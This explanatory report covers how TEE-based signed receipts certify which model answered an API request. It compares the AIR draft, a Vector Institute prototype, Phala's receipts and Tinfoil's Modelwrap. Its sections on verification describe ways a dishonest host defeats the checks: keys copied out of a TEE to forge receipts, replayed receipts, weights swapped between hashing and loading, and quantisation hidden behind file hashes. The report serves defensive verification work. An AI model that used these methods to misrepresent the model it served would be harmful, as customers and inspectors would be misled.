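# What input-output attestation of model serving can and cannot certify

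## Signed model responses and the hardware they rely on

Most people who use a large language model send prompts to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the company states which model wrote the response. Input-output attestation provides evidence for that statement. Software inside a hardware-protected part of the server signs each prompt and response, together with a fingerprint of the model and a record of its settings, so that an outsider can later check where the response came from.

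The statement needs backing because large models are expensive to run and a response's text is poor evidence of which model wrote it. A company can bill for the large model and answer with an older release, a smaller model from the same family, or a quantised copy (one that stores the model's numbers at lower precision). *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a method for catching providers that swap the model on only a fraction of requests, a practice "invisible in any single response". The auditor runs the claimed model locally, measures how surprising each returned text is under that model, and counts the outliers in a batch. With 200 requests, the method caught a provider that substituted 10% of its answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In another setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught nothing, even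 with 400 requests. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model, which customers of closed models do not have.

Honest providers change a model's output in ways that make substitution harder to detect from the text. They choose how much randomness goes into word selection, penalise repetition, and add system prompts (standing instructions that the user never sees), usually without documenting any of it. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers for substitution because of their system prompts.

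*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. Eleven failed a test that tries to recognise a model by its characteristic answers. On a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. It flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more (p = 0.07, on a sample not drawn at random). When the team retested 35 combinations of reseller and model a couple of weeks later, seven had gained or lost a flag. Neither team claims to know which model ran behind any endpoint, since altered instructions or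 cached answers could produce the same differences.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that users had no reliable software-only way to catch a provider determined to cheat, and named protected hardware as the most robust remedy. Detection methods have improved since then, but they still work only on batches of answers, not individual ones, and they have an error rate.

### Who distrusts whom

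Four parties have an interest in what attestation can certify. The model developer trained the model and owns its weights, the billions of numbers that define it. The host controls the physical machines. The user sends prompts and reads responses. The outside inspector, perhaps an auditor or a regulator, took no part in the exchange and wants to check what the others say about it.

Much of the distrust concerns secrecy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, covers the developer, the host and the user. The developer wants to hide the weights from the host and from users. The user wants to hide prompts and responses from the developer and the host. The host wants to show both of them that it cannot see what they are hiding. Input-output attestation also has to address which model ran, because the user and the inspector do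 not want to rely on the host or the developer to tell them. An inspector could settle the matter by demanding all the prompts and the weights, but that would breach the secrecy the others want. Avoiding that breach is a large part of the appeal of checking a signature instead.

One company may fill several roles. A developer that runs its own data centres is also the host, so the secrecy problem between developer and host disappears, but the user's problem remains. Other arrangements involve more parties, and *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists resellers and gateways among them. The paper surveys 50 defences and finds that users cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation, because the host has to install them.

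### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a model of several hundred gigabytes. Changing one byte of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same output. Someone who has the correct hash can therefore check a large file by hashing it and comparing 32 bytes, but the hash doesn't reveal what the file contains or how good it is.

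A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message. Someone without the private key cannot produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. In practice, the signer usually hashes the message first and signs the hash.

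A valid signature shows which key signed a message and that nobody has altered the message since, but it does not show that the message is true. A host could run a small model, write "the large model produced this", and sign that sentence with its own key. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing API responses without special hardware, states that its signatures do not establish the exact weights or the hardware, and that if the signing party is malicious, they prove only that this party signed. To prove more, the private key must be kept where the host cannot use it to sign arbitrary messages.

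### The protected region and its report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that can report what software it holds and that the machine's operator, operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter. The hypervisor is the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones, and it can normally read all of them. Processors commonly protect a TEE by encrypting its data before sending it to the memory chips, with a key that no software can reach. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program in a small amount of memory. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so a company can run an ordinary inference server (the software that loads the weights and generates responses) inside it with little rewriting. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the two main kinds.

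Isolation by itself tells a distant person nothing about what is inside. The hardware therefore takes measurements. A measurement is a hash, recorded by the hardware, of software or data that goes into the TEE. A virtual machine starts in stages (firmware, operating system, application), and the chip can fold each stage into a running record:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{Hash}(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{Hash}(\text{next component}))$$

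Here $r$ is the value in a special register and $\|$ means joining two strings. Software inside the running machine can extend the register but cannot restore an earlier value, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. For example, if the third of ten programs is modified, the final value changes.

The attestation report lists these measurements and the versions of the chip's firmware, and it is signed with a key that the chip vendor certifies. The vendor puts a unique secret into each chip at the factory, and certificates link the signing key to the vendor. The verifier, who may be a user or an inspector, follows the certificates back to the vendor, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with the expected values. The verifier should also check the firmware versions. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*,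 advises treating any machine still on old firmware as insecure from the moment the vendor patches a vulnerability in that firmware.

Software inside the TEE can fill one field of the report, which Intel calls REPORT_DATA, with bytes of its choosing. Typically, the software generates a new key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in that field, so the hardware's signature covers the key. Anyone with the report can then conclude that the matching private key originated in a TEE running the measured code. They can also attribute later signatures from that key to that code, provided the code never releases the key. In the arrangement that *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes, the server also hashes the model weights it has loaded and puts the hash in the report, either in this field or in a measurement register. The hardware doesn't check that this hash matches the weights, so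 the verifier relies on the server code that computed it. The verifier can trust that code because the measurement identifies it.

A report's signature remains valid long after the machine has changed, so a dishonest host could save a report from a well-behaved server and show it to everyone who asks. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the software includes in the report's free field. The verifier then checks that the returned report contains the nonce, which a report saved earlier would not. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft technical standard, requires the party checking freshness to supply the nonce, because a nonce chosen by the server gives no protection against replay.

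The chip vendor is the root of trust for all of this. Anyone who obtains a chip's secret, or who can certify new keys in the vendor's name, can produce valid reports for software that never ran, without owning the chip. Trusting Intel or AMD is probably reasonable for a business that wants to know whether it got the model it paid for. Gloria Z doubts that relying on the vendor would satisfy an inspector under an international treaty, where the inspected party may be a government with leverage over the vendor and physical access to the machines.

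Attestation has another limit that better chips would not remove. It "proves code identity, not benignity" (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*). A measurement identifies a program, but to learn what the program does, somebody has to read its source code, build it, and confirm that the result has the same hash. The attestation report for a server that writes false model names into its signed records would pass every check described so far.

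### Confidential mode on GPUs

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices outside the CPU's protected region. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that on the newer Blackwell generation this mode encrypts data copied between CPU and GPU, commands sent by the CPU, and traffic between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes data in the GPU's own memory as firewalled from the host but unencrypted, which is weaker protection. The GPU issues its own attestation report, signed under NVIDIA's certificates. A verifier must therefore check two reports, because the CPU's report does not cover the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. Yin and Wang also note that when several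 GPUs are used, the host runs the software that configures the switch between them, and neither this software nor the switch's routing tables appear in the evidence a customer can check.

In the 2026 measurements, confidential mode slowed serving by anywhere from about 1% to nearly 40%. The arithmetic is hardly affected. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 0.998 times normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each batch of work the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and that a common inference server sends about 185 batches for every step of text generation. That predicts a delay of roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step, and they measured 2.28.

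Software that makes fewer hand-offs, or does other work during the wait, therefore loses much less. Asad and Grunseid report losses of 34 to 39% for a small model on one B200 GPU with an unmodified server, about 1 to 3% for well-configured serving, and 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Yin and Wang saw serving losses of 13 to 27% on the B300, and recovered more than half of the gap in one workload by changing one scheduling option. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on the older H100. These percentages are relative to the slower, confidential throughput. Relative to normal throughput, which the other two papers use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word.

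The low figures deserve some caution, since Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, as do Yin and Wang, whose B300 results are mostly single runs. Still, the hand-off explanation is specific and predicted the measured delay, so the spread looks more like a difference in software than a disagreement about the hardware. If a host cites the H100 numbers to refuse on grounds of overhead, an inspector can respond with the tuned B200 numbers.

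### From one check at launch to one signature per response

Using only an attestation report, a user's software can check the server when it connects, set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, and refuse to send the prompt if anything is wrong. Several companies already sell private AI services that work this way. But the report describes the server at the time it was made, and it gives the user no evidence about a particular answer to show a third party. If the server's code allows it to load a different model an hour later, the launch report will not show which of the two models answered.

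Input-output attestation means signing a prompt and its response inside a TEE, together with the model's weight hash and the configuration. The configuration is everything else that shapes the response, such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness. The signed record for one response is called a receipt, and its contents vary between designs. For example, the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs a hash covering the system prompt, the input, the model and the output, along with a nonce. A user can keep a receipt for a year and then give it to an inspector who took no part in the original exchange.

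Receipts supplement the launch check. The hardware normally produces its report when the server starts, and the server's software then signs receipts with the key that the report certifies. Tsyrulnikov points out that such a receipt shows that a key bound to the attested software signed these claims. The chip did not verify how that particular response was generated.

A per-response claim is about how one response was produced, for example that weights with a certain hash, on a certain version of an inference server, produced this answer to this prompt. A host-wide claim covers everything the host did and did not do in a period. Gloria Z gives the example of a company declaring that its 10,000-GPU data centre only runs a particular set of models. A receipt is evidence for a per-response claim, but it contains no information about the host's other machines or about a second virtual machine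 on the same machine, so a host-wide claim needs other evidence.

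## How a response is signed and how the signature is checked

Designs for signing responses differ in detail, but they share a setup stage that runs once when the server starts and a signing stage that runs for every response.

As described earlier, software inside the TEE generates a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$, and the chip signs an attestation report $R$ that contains a hash of $pk$. The server also loads the model and computes the weight hash $w$ once, then reuses it, because hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights for each request would take much longer than answering the request.

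When a request $x$ arrives, the server hashes it, generates the response $y$, hashes that too, and signs a record of the exchange:

$$m = \big(H(x),\; H(y),\; w,\; c,\; n,\; i,\; H(R)\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m)$$

The receipt consists of the record $m$ and the signature $\sigma$. The hashes $H(x)$ and $H(y)$ tie it to the exact bytes of the request and the response. Since the receipt contains hashes instead of text, it is short, and its owner can pass it on without sharing the conversation. However, nobody can match a receipt to a conversation they don't have. The weight hash $w$ identifies the model files, and $c$ records the configuration, either in full or as another hash. The nonce $n$ comes from the user and guards against replay, as it does in an attestation report. The counter $i$ goes up by one with each response, so a jump from 41 to 43 suggests a missing receipt.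 $H(R)$ identifies the attestation report used to verify the signing key.

The verifier checks that $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $m$ under $pk$ and that the report matching $H(R)$ contains the hash of $pk$. It then checks the report itself in the usual way. If the verifier doesn't look for the hash of $pk$ in the report, anyone can fool it by generating a key, copying a genuine attestation report from elsewhere, and signing receipts that point to that report.

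In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (2024), Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues built an early version, which they called input-model-output attestation. They ran a small image classifier inside Intel SGX and signed each result with the hardware's attestation key. Producing the attestation took about 6.6 milliseconds, compared with about 70 for the computation. The three newer designs below sign with an attested software key instead, and none of them covers every term in the formula.

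### The Attested Inference Receipt

The most detailed public specification is the Attested Inference Receipt (AIR), written solely by Borys Tsyrulnikov of the company Cyntrisec and submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit, and is not a standard. Version 02, dated 5 July 2026, appears to be the latest, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless he replaces it. Other people have submitted competing drafts. In one of them, *AI Attestation Receipts* (August 2026), the verifier gets the public key through a separate channel, and the key inside the receipt shows only that nobody has altered the contents. Two companies that both advertise "attested receipts" may therefore be offering different things.

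An AIR receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones. The signature covers all 18, but it proves only that the software in the TEE asserted them. Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by what else a verifier could use to confirm them:

| How a verifier can confirm the field | Fields |
|---|---|
| Compare it with something the verifier already holds | Request hash, response hash, weight hash, nonce (optional) |
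| Compare it with a validated attestation report | Hash of the report, software measurements |
| Only by trusting the software that signed it | Issuer, time, receipt identifier, format identifier, model name, model version, policy version, counter, running time, peak memory, security mode, weight-hash method (optional) |

Two thirds of the fields are in the bottom row, including the model's name and the counter. A name such as "large model, version 1.0.0" is therefore only as trustworthy as the software that filled it in. The weight hash is the field to check, although it has its own limits as an identifier. The counter restarts whenever the server does, and malicious software could set it to any number, so Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers to treat it as evidence against replay.

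The security mode must be either "production" or "evaluation". A verifier that relies on receipts for real decisions must reject any marked "evaluation", but it must not treat "production" as evidence that a receipt is trustworthy, because a dishonest server would write that too. Tsyrulnikov notes that the IETF group behind the underlying token format removed a similar field, in which a device declared its own security level, for the same reason.

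The format has no field for the configuration record $c$. The request hash covers a temperature setting (which controls how random the word choice is) if the user sends it in the request, but anything the host adds, such as a hidden system prompt, has no field of its own. Tsyrulnikov lists sampling settings and a separate hash of the system prompt as candidates for a later version. He warns that a signed temperature would still be only the server's claim, since a verifier generally can't rerun the request on a GPU and get an identical answer.

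#### Tying the key to the hardware

Intel TDX leaves 64 bytes free in its report, too few for everything the server has to commit to. The draft fills them with a SHA-512 hash of a longer string, which contains a fixed label, the platform's name, a version number, the public key that protects the network connection, the public key that signs receipts, a nonce for the session and an optional hash of further evidence. The draft fixes the order and the length markers because the verifier has to rebuild the same string from the stated values and get the same 64 bytes. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the server can put the public key directly into a free field of the report.

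The draft also forbids using the signing key for anything except receipts. If the same key signed login tokens or log entries, an attacker might be able to pass off one of those signatures as a receipt.

Tsyrulnikov describes an attack on verifiers that skip this binding. An intruder who runs code inside the TEE copies out the private key and obtains a fresh attestation report, perhaps for different software, then signs receipts that contain the new report's hash. The signature is valid and the hash matches a genuine report, so a verifier that checks only those two things accepts the forgery. Checking that the report contains the key defeats the attack, because the new report doesn't contain it.

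#### Four layers of checks

A verifier must apply four layers of checks in order and stop at the first failure.

1. Structure. The receipt must have the right outer format, be no larger than 65,536 bytes (a typical one is under 1,000), and name Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, as its algorithm. Fixing the algorithm prevents an attacker from switching to a weaker one.
2. Signature. The verifier checks the signature against the public key. It must not read any field before this succeeds.
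3. Fields. Every required field must be present with the right type and length, and there must be no unknown or duplicate fields. A weight hash made up entirely of zeros is an error.
4. Policy. The verifier compares the contents with its own expectations: the time is recent enough, the nonce is the one it sent, the weight hash and hardware platform are the expected ones, and the receipt's identifier has not appeared before.

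Cyntrisec publishes 19 test receipts with its reference software, 17 of them deliberately broken, so that other developers can check that their verifiers reject those 17 and accept the other two.

A receipt that passes all four layers is well formed and carries a valid signature, but these checks do not show that the signing key belongs to a TEE. Tsyrulnikov calls this result "AIR-local" and forbids presenting it as proof that a TEE was involved. The abstract describes a receipt as "Evidence, not an appraisal verdict". To reach a verdict, the verifier must run the usual checks on the attestation report, find the signing key in it, and compare each measurement in the receipt with the corresponding one in the report. It must also reject a TEE in debug mode, which does not protect its contents from the host.

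Checking the measurements is easy to get wrong on Intel TDX because a receipt can omit some of them. It must include the measurements of the virtual machine's early startup stages, but the registers that usually hold the application's measurements are optional, and the server chooses which to include. A host could leave out the register that identifies its modified inference server, and the remaining measurements would still match the report. The verifier must therefore reject any receipt that lacks the registers identifying the application.

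Cyntrisec's own software, which the draft rates as a "Demonstration", doesn't yet complete the full procedure on every platform. It does so on Nitro Enclaves, which Cyntrisec tested on an Amazon machine without a GPU. On Intel TDX and Google's confidential service, the receipt refers to a report made at startup, while a separate report covers the signing key. The draft excludes that arrangement and treats those receipts as AIR-local. Cyntrisec also produced a receipt on a machine with an H100 GPU in confidential mode, but the receipt format covers only the CPU side. Tsyrulnikov prohibits presenting such a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

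### A research prototype that signs in stages

The *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a September 2026 prototype from the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo, uses a chain of signatures in place of a single flat record. It is meant for several parties who want a model to work on their combined private data. The TEE signs the model and the input separately, and then signs an inference that refers to both:

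$$\sigma_{M} = \mathrm{Sign}(H(\text{weights}), n), \qquad \sigma_{in} = \mathrm{Sign}(H(x), n), \qquad \sigma_{inf} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\pi, \sigma_{in}, \sigma_{M}, y),\, n\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the system prompt, and the weights include an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that the team trained to make the model leak less. Since $\sigma_{inf}$ contains the other two signatures, changing the model or the input invalidates it.

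Signing the system prompt is an advance on AIR, but the prompt may be confidential, and a verifier can't recompute a hash of text it has never seen. The team assumes that the prompt's owner publishes a hash in advance, so the verifier can confirm that the prompt matches it without learning what the prompt contains. The formulas omit the sampling settings, even though the prototype's main model generated its answers with random sampling.

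Before the prototype releases an answer, a second model checks whether it leaks private data, and if so, a third model rewrites it. The TEE signs the second model's decision and the third model's rewrite separately, and each signature refers back to $\sigma_{inf}$. The recipient of a rewritten answer therefore needs the whole chain of signatures, because $\sigma_{inf}$ covers the original answer, which the recipient never saw.

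In measurements on a question-answering task, signing added little to the running time. Having the hardware produce an attestation each time added 0.07 to 0.13%, and signing with a software key that the hardware had attested once added 0.003 to 0.005%. By comparison, the leak check took 8.6 seconds per answer. Hashing the weights at startup took about a minute for models with seven to nine billion parameters.

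The prototype can also use a Merkle tree to cover many users with one hardware attestation. It hashes each user's record, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one value, the root, is left. It attests only to the root. With four users A, B, C and D, C receives her own record, D's hash and the combined hash for A and B. From these she can recompute the root and check the attestation without learning anything about the others' questions.

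### Phala's receipts

Phala sells access to models such as GLM-5.3 that run on confidential hardware. Its gateway signs a receipt for every response. The gateway is a server that takes the user's request and passes it to an inference server, which another company may run.

Phala's *Receipt*, a page of the company's developer documentation, lists the fields of a receipt. They include an identifier, the time, the name of the model the customer requested, a digest of the gateway's set of public keys, and a log of events. The log can contain a hash of the request as it arrived, a hash of the request as the gateway forwarded it, the route the gateway chose, the result of its check on the inference server, and hashes of the response as received and as returned. The two request hashes show a customer whether the gateway changed the request, but not how.

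The receipt has no field for a weight hash. The evidence about the model comes from the event in which the gateway records that it verified the inference server. That event contains the identifier of a "session", a separate document with the inference server's identity, the security of the connection, and the attestation evidence for both. Phala acknowledges that the event alone is only the gateway's assertion. A customer who wants more has to fetch the session document and check its evidence. The amount of evidence depends on which company runs the inference server.

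Phala's *Signature* describes an endpoint that uses an older format. The signed text is only the hash of the request, a colon, and the hash of the response, with no model name, time or nonce. Such a signature shows that the holder of a certain key vouched for this pair of texts. Any information about the model has to come from the attestation report for that key. Phala keeps the endpoint for older clients and now attaches the full receipt to it.

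| | Tsyrulnikov's draft | *Trusted Model Environment* | Phala's current receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Software that runs the model | Software that runs the model | Gateway |
| Weights | Hash | Hash, including the adapter | No hash; the model's name only |
| Configuration | Only what the user sent in the request | System prompt | Only what the user sent in the request |
| Nonce | Optional field | In every signature | In the gateway's attestation report, not in the receipt |
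| Counter | Yes, for information only | No | No |

### One prompt from a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an open 70-billion-parameter model that runs in a CVM on a host's eight-GPU Intel TDX machine. The host issues receipts in Tsyrulnikov's format with the full key binding, a binding that Cyntrisec's own software does not currently provide on TDX.

The hospital first needs reference values. The weights are public, so it downloads the model from the developer and computes the weight hash itself. It also needs the expected measurements of the server software.

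The host starts the CVM, and the server loads the model, which is about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. At the speed *Trusted Model Environment* reports, hashing the model would take roughly eight to ten minutes. The server generates its signing key. When the hospital's software connects, it sends a 32-byte nonce and gets back a TDX report that covers both the nonce and the key. The software validates this report, then collects and checks a separate one for each of the eight GPUs, because the receipts will not cover the GPUs.

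A pharmacist sends a patient's medication list and asks whether any two of the drugs interact. The hospital's software keeps a copy of the exact bytes it sends. Inside the CVM, the server hashes those bytes, passes the text to the model, and then hashes the answer. It puts both hashes in the record, along with the weight hash from startup, the time, a fresh random identifier, the counter (say 4,118), the hospital's nonce and the hash of the TDX report. It signs the record and returns the receipt with the answer.

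The hospital's verifier runs the four layers using the public key that it found in the TDX report. It hashes its own copies of the request and the answer and compares the results with the receipt. Finally, it confirms that the report hash in the receipt belongs to the report that it validated, and that the measurements agree. If the host has lied, a different check fails depending on the lie:

| What the host did | What fails | What the hospital needs to catch it |
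|---|---|---|
| Altered the answer after the server signed it | Response hash | The exact bytes of the answer |
| Edited the receipt, for example to change the weight hash | Signature (layer 2) | The public key from the report |
| Sent an old receipt | Nonce, repeated identifier or time (layer 4) | Its own nonce and a list of earlier identifiers |
| Loaded a smaller model | Weight hash (layer 4) | The hash of the genuine weights |
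| Signed with a key of its own | Key binding | The attestation report |
| Ran modified server software | Measurements | The expected measurements |

The third of the four layers in Tsyrulnikov's draft checks only that the response hash is 32 bytes long, so whoever holds the text must recompute the hash to detect alterations. A verifier that implemented only the four layers would accept a genuine receipt attached to a forged answer. Harmless changes also break the match, such as when the hospital's records system trims a trailing space or converts the answer to another file format. Phala has the same issue with answers that arrive piece by piece. Its hash covers the complete stream, including the technical markers between the pieces, so a client that saves only the readable text cannot check it later.

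The nonce check alone does not catch every replayed receipt. In the TDX construction, all receipts from a session carry the same nonce, which must match the one in the report. The check therefore rejects a receipt from last week's session but accepts one from an hour ago in the current session. If that receipt belonged to a different question, its request hash would not match. If the pharmacist had asked the same question twice and the host returned a stored answer with its old receipt, only the repeated identifier or the time would reveal the replay, so the hospital has to keep a list of the identifiers it has seen.

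A host that signs receipts with its own key produces valid signatures. If the host also supplied the public key, and the hospital did not check that this key appears in the report, all four layers would pass. Similarly, the weight-hash check catches a smaller model only if the software reports the true hash of the model being served, and the only evidence for this is the measurements and the source code.

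If an inspector asks about the answer a year later, the hospital hands over the stored request and answer, the receipt, and the TDX report with its certificates. The inspector can repeat nearly every check, but not the one for freshness, because the hospital chose the nonce and the time in the receipt comes from the server's clock. The nonce is evidence of freshness only to the hospital. An inspector who trusts neither party about when the exchange happened would need an outside record, such as a public log that timestamped the receipt on the day of the exchange.

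The hospital should also be careful about who sees its receipts. If the answer to the pharmacist's question had been only "yes" or "no", anyone with the receipt could hash both words and see which one matched. Tsyrulnikov suggests mixing a secret random value into the text before hashing, but an inspector would then need that value as well as the text.

### Who offers signed responses in late 2026

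Phala runs a documented commercial service whose normal interface includes signed receipts. The other two designs are not products. Cyntrisec's software is a demonstration, and *Trusted Model Environment* promises to release its code on publication.

None of these designs comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models account for much of the demand for proof of which model answered. Their customers could not use the hospital's method unchanged because the weights are secret. The developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, would have to publish the reference hash.

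Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is more optimistic about the wider field. He rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, based on documents from four vendors, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. His top rating requires only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that it signs every response. He found that this readiness holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited capabilities. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has strong technical capabilities.

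Even when a service signs its responses, customers have to do the checking themselves. According to Phala, an ordinary HTTP client, which most applications use to call an API, doesn't verify the gateway's attestation or the receipts, so a customer who wants those checks has to install Phala's verifier or its proxy. The customer also needs a list of approved software releases from an independent source, because they shouldn't rely on the gateway's own statement about its source code. A receipt is available only to the API key that made the request, and any other key gets a "not found" error. An inspector therefore can't collect receipts directly from Phala, and the customer has to fetch them and keep them with the exact text they cover.

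## What the weight hash identifies

The weight hash is the receipt's best evidence of which model replied, but it identifies a set of files. Before the weights reach the GPU's memory, where it computes with them, software reads and converts them, and sometimes compresses them or combines them with others. A hash taken at one stage is only indirect evidence of the weights at later stages.

### From the disk to the GPU

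A published model is a folder of files. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the folder holds dozens of weight files that total about 140 GB, a tokenizer (the table that turns text into the numbered pieces the model works on), and a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers. After the CVM starts, the inference server reads these files into protected memory, converts the weights to the format it computes in, and copies them to the GPU.

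The server may also compress the weights as it loads them. Storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks 140 GB to about 35 GB, so the model needs fewer GPUs. Or the server may apply an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a layer's large weight matrix $W$ alone and adds two thin trained matrices, $A$ and $B$. For an input $h$, the layer then computes

$$f(h) = Wh + \lambda B(Ah)$$

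where the scale $\lambda$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. The server can merge the adapter by computing $W + \lambda BA$ once, or keep the two apart and switch adapters between requests.

| Where the hash is taken | What it fixes | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Files on disk, before loading | The bytes on disk at that moment | The files themselves, and everything in the rows below |
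| Bytes in protected memory, as the server reads them | The bytes the server received | Conversion, compression, merged adapters |
| Converted numbers, before the copy to the GPU | The numbers sent to the GPU | Adapters or weights loaded later |
| GPU memory, while serving | The numbers in use at that moment | Anything loaded after the check |

A hash taken after the weights are loaded into GPU memory is better evidence of what ran, but it is harder to check. The layout of the weights in memory depends on the server's version and on how many GPUs share the model, so a verifier would have to copy the host's whole setup to compute a reference value, whereas anyone with the weight files can compute the reference for a file hash.

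In the hospital example, that convenience would let a compressed model pass the check. Suppose the host loads the genuine 70-billion-parameter model, hashes the files, and compresses the weights to four bits on the way to the GPU. Every receipt then carries the correct weight hash, although a quantised copy produced the answers. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges in his draft that the hash identifies the stored files, and that compression and other optimisations can make the running model differ numerically from them. To rule out such changes, the hospital has to inspect the server's code and startup options, and the measurements have to cover both.

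### Why measured code has to handle the hash

Anyone can copy the weight hash of an open model into a receipt, so the hash is useful as evidence only if measured software produced it or acted on it.

One approach is for the server to record the hash of whatever model it loads and report it to the verifier, who compares it with the expected value. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* works this way. The same server software, with the same measurements, can serve any model. But if the host supplies the wrong model, the server still answers, and only a verifier who compares the hashes will notice.

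The other approach is to enforce an expected weight hash. The hardware's launch measurement covers that hash, and the measured software loads only weights that match it. A verifier who has approved the measurements doesn't need the server to report a weight hash, but each new model changes the measurements, so somebody has to publish new reference values.

Either approach can fail if the server checks one copy of the weights and loads another. The host can't touch protected memory, but it controls the disk, so it can return genuine bytes when the server reads the file to hash it and different bytes when the server reads it again to load it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) tested this kind of swap on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, running on a CPU inside a TDX virtual machine. One version of the server checked the file's hash and then let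 the inference library open the file again by its path. Replacing the base model's weight file between the two steps changed all 180 outputs. The other version read the file once, hashed those bytes in memory, and built the model from the same bytes, and all 180 of its outputs stayed the same. Both versions refused to load a file that had been replaced before the check, so an ordinary tampering test would not have distinguished them.

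Li and colleagues found that a read-only image also closes the gap. When the model files were stored where the server's user account could not write, both loading methods gave identical outputs in 144 comparisons, and all 24 attempts to overwrite a file failed. An auditor reading the server's code should therefore check that either the code hashes the same bytes it loads or nothing can change the file between the two reads.

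### Modelwrap: checking every read from the disk

Tinfoil, a company that sells access to open models on confidential hardware, checks every read using a design it calls Modelwrap (Tinfoil, 2026). Modelwrap packs all the files from a specific version of a model on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, into a single read-only disk image. It then cuts the image into 4,096-byte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them, combining 128 hashes at a time instead of two. For a 140 GB model, the tree has four layers and adds about 0.8% to the image size.

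The launch measurement has to cover the root hash, because the hardware does not measure weights that the server loads after startup. In Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the root hash goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the kernel command line, the list of options that the operating system receives when it starts. The hardware measures that line, so changing the model changes the root hash and therefore the measurement in the attestation report.

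Each time the inference server reads a block of the weights, a Linux kernel component called dm-verity intercepts the read. It hashes the block, follows the hash tree up to the root, and compares the result with the committed root hash. If they differ, the server gets a read error instead of data. Because dm-verity checks every block as the server reads it, the host gains nothing by swapping files after an earlier check. The server software needs no changes, so Tinfoil can run standard vLLM, a popular open-source inference server.

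In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with these checks. This delay occurs once per server start. After the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no further checks and generation runs at full speed.

A matching root hash shows that whatever the server read from the weight volume was genuine. This is weaker than the claim in Tinfoil's post that the protected server is running exactly those weights. An unmodified inference server could still compress the weights after reading them or fetch an adapter from somewhere else, if its options allow it. A customer who wants the stronger conclusion also has to inspect the container images (the packaged software that the server runs), which the same measurement covers because the configuration file names them.

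The customer gets the root hash from the attestation report, so the receipt doesn't need a separate field for it. A receipt that includes the hash of such a report would already be tied to the weights, provided the server could load only that model.

### Compression inside the protected region

Sometimes the host has a good reason to serve a compressed model, for example because the full one does not fit in memory. The file's hash then matches nothing the developer published. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) handles this by doing the compression inside a TEE as well. The developer encrypts the model $M$ with a key that only the TEE can recover. The TEE decrypts it, computes the compressed version $M_q$, hashes both, and publishes, in a public log, an attestation that binds $H(M)$ to $H(M_q)$. It then returns the compressed model, encrypted, to the developer. Anyone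 who sees $H(M_q)$ in a serving record can trace it to $M$ without seeing either set of weights.

In the serving step of their protocol, the TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its initial report. It then loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in those attestations.

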